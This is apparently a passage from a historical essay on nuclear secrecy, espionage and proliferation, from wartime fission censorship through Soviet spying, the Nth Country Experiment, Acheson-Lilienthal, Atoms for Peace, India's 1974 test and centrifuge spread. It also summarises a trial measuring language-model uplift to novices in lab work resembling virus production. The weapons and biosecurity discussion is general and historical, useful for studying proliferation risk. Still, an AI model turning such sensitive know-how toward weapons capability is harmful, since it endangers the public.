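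Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the cheapest candidate. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist in the group, sided with Szilard and asked Fermi not to publish. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

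On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, but physicists as far away as Britain protested against its publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just started writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Within weeks his committee was reading American papers on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones, with no government official involved. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley later submitted two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a 2021 review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

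Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea of a plutonium bomb from Germany. Ord reports that German physicists worked it out in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and that the British did so early in 1941. Soviet physicists, however, learned of plutonium's value from spies in 1943, and only then went back to the Berkeley letter on neptunium, which had been in print for nearly three years.

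The secrecy may have set the Soviet physicists back more in reactor design. They measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940, but they considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which works only with enriched uranium. In 1939 Szilard had found that separate lumps of natural uranium, spaced through the graphite, would work. His withheld paper could have pointed the Soviet team to this design three years before its spies did, though the team might have overlooked it, as it overlooked the letter on neptunium. The German invasion of 1941 also interrupted Soviet fission research, so the secrecy probably delayed the team by much less than three years.

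### Did the silence about graphite mislead Germany?

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured the best German graphite and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Many later accounts, including *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in different countries, also treat Bothe's result as a mistake with serious consequences. Rudolf Peierls partly disagreed. In a passage quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he wrote that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities at levels too low for chemists to detect.

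*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the measurements from the German wartime reports. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure means fewer neutrons are lost. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 for pure carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite. He then subtracted the effect of the impurities he knew about, which left 7.5, plus or minus 1, for carbon itself.

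Bothe and Fermi had both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. With the modern value, Bothe's graphite comes out at 7.7, almost exactly Höcker's limit, the graphite the Americans made for their first reactor at 4.1, and pure carbon at about 3.2. Bothe was therefore right that his graphite was unsuitable, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

Fermi's secret figure was 3.0. Park and colleagues think this low value was a mistake, because a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. If Bothe had read it, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample. But by April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen had found boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, in that graphite without American help. In February 1942 the German army's review of the project acknowledged the impurities but concluded that it was practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans had made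 it because a Pennsylvania company sold an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, and because their project could take over a manufacturer's capacity. Germany had received no American coke since January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

Park and colleagues make a strong case that Germany lacked the right material. They are less able to show how hard the Germans would have looked for it after reading an encouraging figure in the summer of 1940, before the shortages became so severe. A working reactor would have been only the first step towards a bomb. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) estimate that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an aggressive project by about the middle of 1940, and they conclude that it never began a bomb project at all. They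 dispute the historian Mark Walker's view that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but agree with him that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial effort needed. According to Walker's explanation in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, officials and scientists thought nobody could build the weapon in time for the war.

Fermi's silence therefore denied the German project one possible encouragement, but the project had larger obstacles. Similarly, according to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans, judging by what people could have expected at the time, but the delay may have made little difference to the outcome.

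### Flerov notices the gap

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and the American journal *Physical Review* printed their report. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the best-known people in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet physicists go back to the subject.

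Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, but the Americans began systematic self-censorship only that summer, and Flerov's letter dates from 1942. Breit's committee had let harmless papers through, though evidently too few to hide the gap in publication. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this side effect of secrecy.

It is hard to say how much Flerov's letter achieved. Soviet agents in London had reported on British bomb research the previous autumn, so Stalin's government had better evidence than the names missing from journals. In September 1942 it ordered work to resume, though the project still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Without Flerov's letter, the spies' reports would probably have led to much the same decision.

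### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published Henry Smyth's official history of the project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected the scientists to scatter after the war and some of what they knew to leak. With much of the basic information public, he could make clear what was still secret and prosecute anyone who revealed it. Smyth covered isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium. He left out implosion, the method that made the plutonium bomb work, and some other technical details.

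A foreign reader could learn a good deal from Smyth's account, in Atomic Archive's text, without any formulas. In May 1942 James Conant thought that five ways of making bomb material were about equally likely to succeed, and that pushing them all to production would mean committing $500 million. He feared that dropping any one of them might cause a serious delay. A government that read this in August 1945 knew, as Conant had not, that several of the methods had worked, so it could spend money on them without fearing that the whole effort might fail.

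Smyth also printed a June 1942 judgement by Bush, Conant and General Wilhelm Styer that, if four separate methods all looked promising to expert scientists, the enemy could certainly get the same result "provided he had sufficient time". They were thinking of Germany, but the reasoning applied to any industrial country. Groves had overseen the publication of this official argument that others could build the bomb, yet in the autumn of 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years.

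The Soviet Union probably gained less from the Smyth Report than another country would have, because its spies had already reported most of the contents. Ord thinks the book mainly confirmed intelligence that was sometimes unreliable. The first printing, however, also contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, a build-up of neutron-absorbing material that had briefly shut down the first big American production reactor in 1944. Groves's staff cut the sentence from the next printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the cut, and saw that the subject was important. A Moscow publisher also issued a Russian translation in early 1946, which let engineers study the American project even if the security police would never have allowed them to see a spy's report.

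American physicists outside the project soon went further than Smyth had. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the bomb in the autumn of 1945. They started from Smyth's published report and, in the article's words, "extrapolated into dangerous territory". The War Department objected when they compiled their notes into a book. The nine physicists opposed secrecy in science, as did the Manhattan Project veterans who argued that there was "no secret to be kept". The Pennsylvania group's work suggests that Groves's limits on disclosure protected less than he had hoped, since the group could reason past them within months.

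### What the spies passed

The Soviet Union had several agents inside the British and American projects, and four of them show the range of what it obtained.

| Agent | Position | When | What he passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister, Lord Hankey | Autumn 1941 | The British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible |
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist in the British project, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | 1941 to 1949, with gaps | British calculations, work on gaseous diffusion and, in February and June 1945, descriptions of the plutonium bomb |
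| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos, aged 19 | From late 1944 | An account of Los Alamos and the principle of implosion |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | 1945 | Notes and rough sketches of bomb components |

Cairncross's part is the least certain. He denied passing atomic secrets, and some historians credit the diplomat Donald Maclean with the 1941 report. Fuchs was by far the most valuable, because he understood the whole design and wrote clear scientific accounts of it. Greenglass had little scientific training and mainly corroborated what the physicists had said. Hall's information also let Soviet scientists check Fuchs's, since neither man knew the other was spying.

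American codebreakers who read wartime Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed the following January. Williams, in *The Fuchs Case*, describes how the authorities hid the source of the discovery from the public to protect a political secret as well as an atomic one. Secrecy also hampered the forecasters. Gordin notes that the well-known postwar estimates did not explicitly account for Soviet penetration of the project, and that Groves, who knew most about it, seems not to have taken it into account. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said publicly that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". This was true of the design, though the Soviet Union was still two years from a test.

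### How much time the spies saved

Historians commonly say that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least eighteen months, based on what known spies had handed over and without access to Soviet records. The historian David Holloway, who used Russian sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so his dates imply a saving of sixteen months to a little over three years. The lower half of that range matches the usual figure.

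The best evidence for these estimates is the second Soviet bomb. The first was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, because Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, wanted a design that was known to work. Soviet physicists meanwhile developed a better design of their own, which they tested on 24 September 1951, about two years after the copy. On this reasoning, without Fuchs the Soviet Union would not have tested a bomb until its own design was ready.

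On that evidence alone, two years is too long an estimate of the time saved, because the physicists would have finished their own design sooner if they had not been busy copying another. But they also learned from the copy, which suggests that it saved them more time. A country needs both a design and the material to test a bomb, and the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium until the summer of 1949. It could not have tested a bomb much earlier, however good the stolen drawings were. The design information saved only the time that Soviet physicists would otherwise have spent with enough plutonium but no way to use it.

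The earlier intelligence may have mattered as much as the drawings. Soviet physicists would surely have thought of plutonium and natural-uranium reactors eventually without the 1943 reports, but a wrong turn at that stage could have delayed their choice of which plants to build after the war. The time saved is harder to measure than the two years between the first two Soviet tests, because no Soviet reactor project went ahead without the information.

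The stolen information also left the Soviets with much of the work to do. Beria feared that the Americans had planted false data, so Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements and calculations. The country still had to find the ore, purify the graphite, build the reactors and train the workforce. Fuchs, who knew the design as well as anyone, told his British interrogator that the date of the test had surprised him because he had not thought Soviet industry could use his information so quickly. Groves had underestimated Soviet industry in much the same way.

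If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, perfect secrecy would have prolonged the atomic monopoly to 1950 or 1951. Many of the forecasts in the previous section were for about that time, so Szilard, Bethe and Seitz may have estimated fairly well how long the Soviet Union would have needed without spies. An extra year or two would have been useful to a government planning its defence, but not enough to change the conclusion that the Franck committee and Bush had reached.

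### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how far a country without spies could get toward a bomb using published information. The Nth Country Experiment took its name from the "Nth country problem", a phrase of the time for the prospect that an unknown number of states might follow the first four. The laboratory gave the task to David Pipkorn and David Dobson, physicists who had just finished their doctorates and were not weapons designers. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular post at the laboratory in 1966.

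The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains declassified records, published the experiment's surviving documents in January 2025. The rules required the physicists to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a few such weapons would give a small nation influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. A committee supervised them, and all communication with it had to be in writing so that nobody's reactions gave anything away. The physicists held security clearances because, under American law, any weapon design they thought of was immediately secret.

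The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, and it took three. The physicists chose to design an implosion bomb because they found it a more interesting problem and thought it had more potential, although they acknowledged they could have finished a simpler uranium weapon much sooner. They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The following April they put the design through a "hypothetical test" on paper. Dobson and Selden then presented it to officials and weapons scientists around the country, in the style of a television news programme. They learned that the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited their report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion. A State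 Department notice of one briefing described the result as a workable design by three physicists working part-time.

The experiment has clear limits. It assumed that the country already had plutonium, which the laboratory treated as the major expense. One appendix estimated about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. No one built the device or tried to make its parts, so the claim that it would have worked depends on the judgement of experts who compared it with secret designs. Some of those experts had doubts. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that the report includes a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but censors have blacked out so much of it that the substance is unclear. In one surviving remark on the choice of design, Eby and Germain thought it logical for scientists to choose the more interesting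 problem, but pointed out that a government might prefer the quicker result.

The physicists also had advantages that few small countries had in 1964. Frank said that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because the laboratory selected strictly and these men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had excellent computers and one of the best technical libraries in the world. They admitted that they had come across possible security leaks at the laboratory and in print, although the details remain secret. The National Security Archive links Frank's comments to the idea of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

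Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that secrecy about the basic design could have held back a determined state by the 1960s. These men had two advantages over the Los Alamos scientists of 1943 that secrecy could no longer remove. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. Much of that work had nothing to do with weapons, so censors would not have stopped it. The experiment cannot show how much the published literature helped, because no second team attempted the task without it.

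### A randomised trial in biology

A later trial in biology had a comparison group, which the Livermore experiment lacked. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of practical tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus in a laboratory.

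Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance easily explains the difference, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points against the models to about six in their favour, so the result is consistent even with a model that nearly doubled the completion rate. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially help novices to complete the work, though they may have given modest help along the way. AI companies have released much stronger models since then.

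The two experiments measured different things. Dobson and Selden only had to produce a design on paper. The novices had plenty of written information, but most of them failed in the laboratory. Random assignment let Hong and colleagues estimate how much one source of help added for an average beginner, which Livermore could not do with a single team. But Livermore was asking whether anyone could produce a design at all, and one success by capable people is enough to answer that. A trial of 153 novices gives little evidence about what a few well-trained specialists could do with three years and a government behind them, and a government would not choose people for a weapons programme at random.

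## Civil nuclear power as a route to the bomb: what was understood from 1946 on

The Livermore physicists could assume they had plutonium, but a real government would have to make it or enrich uranium. Within months of the war's end, American officials were asking whether a country might do so through a civil nuclear industry. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb. The following January the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives.

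### The Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946

The consultants began with the idea most people had, a treaty banning atomic weapons and inspectors to enforce it. They expected at first only to list some alternatives, but after seven weeks of work, including visits to the plants, they all rejected a system that relied on inspection. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that work on atomic energy for peace and for bombs was "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A promise to use the plants only for peace would therefore depend on each government's good faith, and governments that doubted their neighbours would have a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

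Inspectors could not remove that doubt. They would have to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could not look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Guarding one gaseous diffusion plant against theft would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Able people would also be unlikely to want a career of looking for bad faith in others.

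If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to discover the purpose of each mine. The consultants therefore proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine it. Any other mine would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended, and other governments would know at once that something was wrong.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to carry out all the atomic work it classed as dangerous. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that made plutonium, reprocess their fuel and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and they could run small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries.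 Its guards could not stop a government from seizing the plants in its territory, but other governments would see the seizure and could turn to the plants in theirs.

This was a better forecast than anything the physicists had written during the war. The Franck committee had expected other countries to repeat the Manhattan Project, whereas the consultants saw that a country could get most of the way to a bomb while building an industry that everyone approved of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous, and the consultants thought such plants would "quite probably" always be, but they added that this was "not a law of nature". They therefore wanted the Authority to do its own research, so that it would learn of a smaller-scale method before anyone could use it in secret.

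The consultants were too gloomy about national control. They wrote that if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves, the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless". Nations have done so ever since, and the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors to check on them worldwide. Most countries with reactors or enrichment plants have never made a bomb. But the consultants were right that such plants make other countries suspicious, as the attacks on Iran's sites show.

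Acheson's committee, which included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Groves, sent the report on with a covering letter. The committee wrote that the Americans would have to reveal some secrets to explain the plan to other governments, and estimated that this might save up to a year for a nation able to arm itself within five years. It seriously doubted that any nation except Britain or Canada could move that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years and five months later. Bush and Conant had themselves written "three or four years" in 1944, so they signed a less accurate forecast than their own, perhaps to reach agreement with Groves.

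### The hope of denaturing

The consultants could license power reactors only because they believed in denaturing. This was their word for the Franck committee's idea of diluting fissile material with another isotope so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The added isotope is uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium. Plutonium-240 builds up in reactor fuel and releases stray neutrons that can set off a bomb too early. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but they thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few weapons.

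The public mistook denaturing for a solution. On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department released a correction by twelve scientists whom Groves had called together (reproduced by Atomic Archive). The signers included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Arthur Compton and Glenn Seaborg. They wrote that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months. Unless other governments could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed, it would be unwise to count on even a year's warning. With some materials, denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. The scientists still expected denaturing to be of some help within the Authority's system.

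Denaturing works for uranium but not for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, and disclosed the test in 1977. The twelve scientists had hinted at this weakness in 1946, but secrecy kept them from saying which material they meant. Anyone who later assumed that plutonium from a power station was harmless was relying on an idea its supporters had qualified within a fortnight.

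### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which Stalin had agreed to set up. Baruch kept the Authority, but in his speech of 14 June 1946 he also demanded guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

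The consultants had left punishment out because their plan was meant to warn other governments, which would then decide what to do. Acheson thought Baruch's clause added nothing, because the only way to punish a great power was to fight it, and a UN veto could not prevent a war. But the clause gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse, since the veto was its main protection in the UN, where the Americans could usually count on a majority.

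Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the making and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the commission would work out methods of control afterwards. This was the kind of treaty the consultants had rejected, one that rested on governments' word. It would also have disarmed only the United States, because no other country had a bomb.

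His objections to the American plan were still serious. Barnard and colleagues had written that the Authority must begin with raw materials, so foreign geologists would have searched the Soviet Union for uranium while it was hiding both its ore and its bomb project. Acheson's committee had pointed out that nothing in the plan required the Americans to stop making bombs at the start. The Soviet Union would therefore have given up its secrets before the United States gave up its weapons. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini in July, during the talks.

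On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the episode as a precedent for artificial intelligence in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. Mistrust had grown since early 1945, the two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Historians have found no sign that Stalin would have stopped his bomb project for any American offer.

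In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect mines and plants under national ownership. The Western majority rejected this as too weak. Yet the system the world later adopted is closer to the Soviet proposal than to Baruch's. Governments own their plants and declare them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records of nuclear material.

### Atoms for Peace

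For seven years after the war the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself, and even Britain lost its wartime access. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower announced a different policy to the United Nations. He said the knowledge of how to build atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The consultants of 1946 had also expected the technology to spread, but they had wanted to keep the dangerous plants out of national hands. Eisenhower's programme, known as Atoms for Peace, would help countries build their own nuclear industries.

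The Soviet government objected that the American offer to share civil nuclear technology would spread the means of making bombs. In the spring of 1954 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that reactors supplied for peaceful purposes would make material for weapons. Dulles thought Molotov had misunderstood the science. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, recalled having to tell him that Molotov was right. Molotov had a diplomatic interest in making the American offer look dangerous, and Smith gave his account many years later. But the story is believable, because the consultants had already explained the danger in a pamphlet that the American government sold to the public.

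Some senior officials therefore did not understand the risk, although their own experts did. The government went ahead mainly for political reasons. Eisenhower wanted to show the world something hopeful after years of bomb tests. He also noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Other countries were going to build reactors anyway, and could buy them from Britain, Canada or the Soviet Union. By supplying the equipment, the United States could at least attach conditions.

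Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow exports. The early agreements limited each country to about six kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent, for small research reactors. These limits followed the consultants' idea of a safe reactor, which would contain too little material for a bomb, in a form unsuitable for one. The limits did not last, and within a few years the United States was exporting research fuel enriched to about 90 per cent, including the fuel for a reactor in Tehran that started in 1967.

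Information spread more widely than fuel. American laboratories trained thousands of foreign scientists and engineers, more than a thousand of them from India. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, delegates published much that had been secret, including chemical methods for separating plutonium from used fuel. Britain later published details of its Calder Hall reactors, which made both electricity and plutonium for weapons. North Korea used that design as the basis for the reactor that supplied the plutonium for its first bombs.

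The clearest warning came from Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, who stood to benefit from weak safeguards. In 1956, when governments were negotiating the IAEA's founding statute, he argued against strict safeguards. He said a country could accept the agency's help, obey all its rules, and use what it had learned in a parallel programme that no inspector had a right to see. He concluded that safeguards on aid were futile, and he was right that they could not prevent such a programme.

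### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

India did not need a parallel programme. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, as part of its aid to Asian countries. The reactor burned natural uranium, so India could make the fuel itself, and the United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor, named CIRUS for Canada, India, Reactor and United States, started in 1960.

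India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither contract provided for inspection. The IAEA did not yet exist when the three governments signed, and India opposed inspection on principle because the existing nuclear powers would not have to submit to it. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister, had told India's constituent assembly in 1948 that he hoped to use atomic energy for peace, but that no pious sentiments would stop the nation from using it otherwise if it had to.

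A 40-megawatt reactor of this type makes enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. By the consultants' test the reactor was dangerous, because it made large amounts of plutonium from natural uranium. India then built a reprocessing plant next to it, using the published chemistry, and was separating plutonium by the mid-1960s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and Indian politicians began to argue openly for a bomb.

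By then the suppliers understood that India might use plutonium from CIRUS in an explosive. In 1970 the American government told India that it would regard any such use as a breach of the heavy-water contract. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, gave Indira Gandhi a similar warning in 1971. India did not accept this reading of its promise. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS under the desert at Pokhran, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

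India had some grounds for calling its nuclear explosion peaceful. The Americans had spent years studying how to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign, promised its members the benefits of such explosions. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Canada and the United States had forbidden India to use their nuclear assistance for military purposes, and India classed the explosion as peaceful. The consultants had foreseen this weakness in any agreement that relied on distinguishing peaceful from military purposes.

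Canada stopped its nuclear aid to India within days. The next year, the main supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on export rules, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their rules closed the gap India had used, which suggests the suppliers of 1956 could have demanded inspection if they had been willing to risk losing the sale. Inspection probably would not have kept India from getting a bomb, though. India had the scientists and the ore, and it could have built a similar reactor a few years later, as it did in the 1980s.

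### The centrifuge

Reactors are hard to hide because they give off heat, and reprocessing plants release gases that outsiders can detect. The consultants had relied on this when they wrote that the total effort from mine to bomb would be impossible to conceal. The gas centrifuge weakened that argument. It spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving gas a little richer in uranium-235 near the middle. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

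American wartime centrifuges had kept breaking down. Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists, among them Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, then developed a short, simple one that ran reliably. American officials saw some danger in centrifuges before they knew about this design. In 1954, when James Conant was American High Commissioner in Germany, Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges and openly asked the occupation authorities for permission to buy three (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). The State Department decided that the sale was "contrary to U.S. interests", and the responsible Allied board refused it that November. Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended.

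The Americans meanwhile did little work on centrifuges. In November 1954 a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, recommended an orderly development programme, but nobody carried it out. AEC staff later explained, in a paper posted by the National Security Archive (2022), that the country did not need another enrichment plant, that centrifuges looked more expensive than gaseous diffusion, and that money was short. The consultants of 1946 had warned that an agency responsible for control must lead in the technology, and on centrifuges the AEC had fallen behind.

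The AEC changed its mind about centrifuges because of Zippe, who briefed American officials in 1957 after his release and rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960. *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall 1959), a memorandum by the AEC's director of classification, urged secrecy so that an "unfriendly nation" would not get a way of enriching uranium that used little electricity. Union Carbide then estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to make bomb material with centrifuges, and revised its estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives both sets of estimates.

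| Kind of country | Examples in 1960 | Years needed, 1960 estimate | Years needed without knowledge of American work, 1964 | Years needed with it, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it | 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

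The last two columns show that Union Carbide thought secrecy would delay countries with some industry by two or three years and might stop those with little industry altogether. The company also found that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion, and would fit in a modest-sized building. AEC staff judged the centrifuge slightly more attractive to a country seeking the bomb than a plutonium reactor, which was harder to hide and needed more labour and uranium. In February 1960 they told other officials that about twenty countries could build a plant making enough enriched uranium for ten weapons a year.

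The officials doubted that secrecy would work. Arthur Hartman of the State Department wrote that German firms might tell both governments "to go to hell", and he suggested an internationally controlled plant instead, a small version of the 1946 plan. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, proposed selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that nobody else would enter the business. At a closed hearing of Congress's atomic energy committee in August 1960, he conceded that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". Senator Albert Gore asked whether Brazil could copy the machines it had bought, and Marshall replied that Brazil did not know how. In Time's *Atoms at Retail*, Gore publicly repeated the warning he had heard in private, that many nations, not just a few, could now make material for bombs.

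West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their new centrifuge work, and Britain had already classified its own. The Germans worried that secrecy would make them look as if they were building a bomb, and they were furious when the confidential talks leaked to a trade magazine within weeks. Secrecy held well inside the United States. Burr reports that by late 1966 only 495 Americans were cleared for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

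### Khan's network

In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch company, copied centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a joint enterprise of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took them home, and his agents bought the parts from Western suppliers, often as ordinary industrial equipment. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta was making weapon-grade uranium by the early or middle 1980s, about eight years after the project began. Union Carbide had predicted roughly that timescale for a country with stolen knowledge and imported equipment. Khan's organisation then sold designs and machines to other governments. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that in 2004 he confessed to supplying at least Iran, Libya and North Korea.

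The officials of 1960 predicted the method much better than they predicted which countries would use it. According to Burr's account of the August hearing, they worried about China, Cuba, Israel, Egypt, Japan, Argentina and Brazil. None of those countries got its first bomb from centrifuges, and Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea are not on the list. The time estimates were also less reliable than Pakistan's case suggests. Iran began its programme in the mid-1980s and, even with Khan's help, did not enrich uranium in a working cascade until 2006.

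Khan may have mattered less than his reputation suggests. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and argued that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help. By his count, fourteen countries did so with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved, and that most countries that mastered the centrifuge stopped short of a bomb. He concluded that governments should address why states want weapons, because they can no longer withhold the means to make them.

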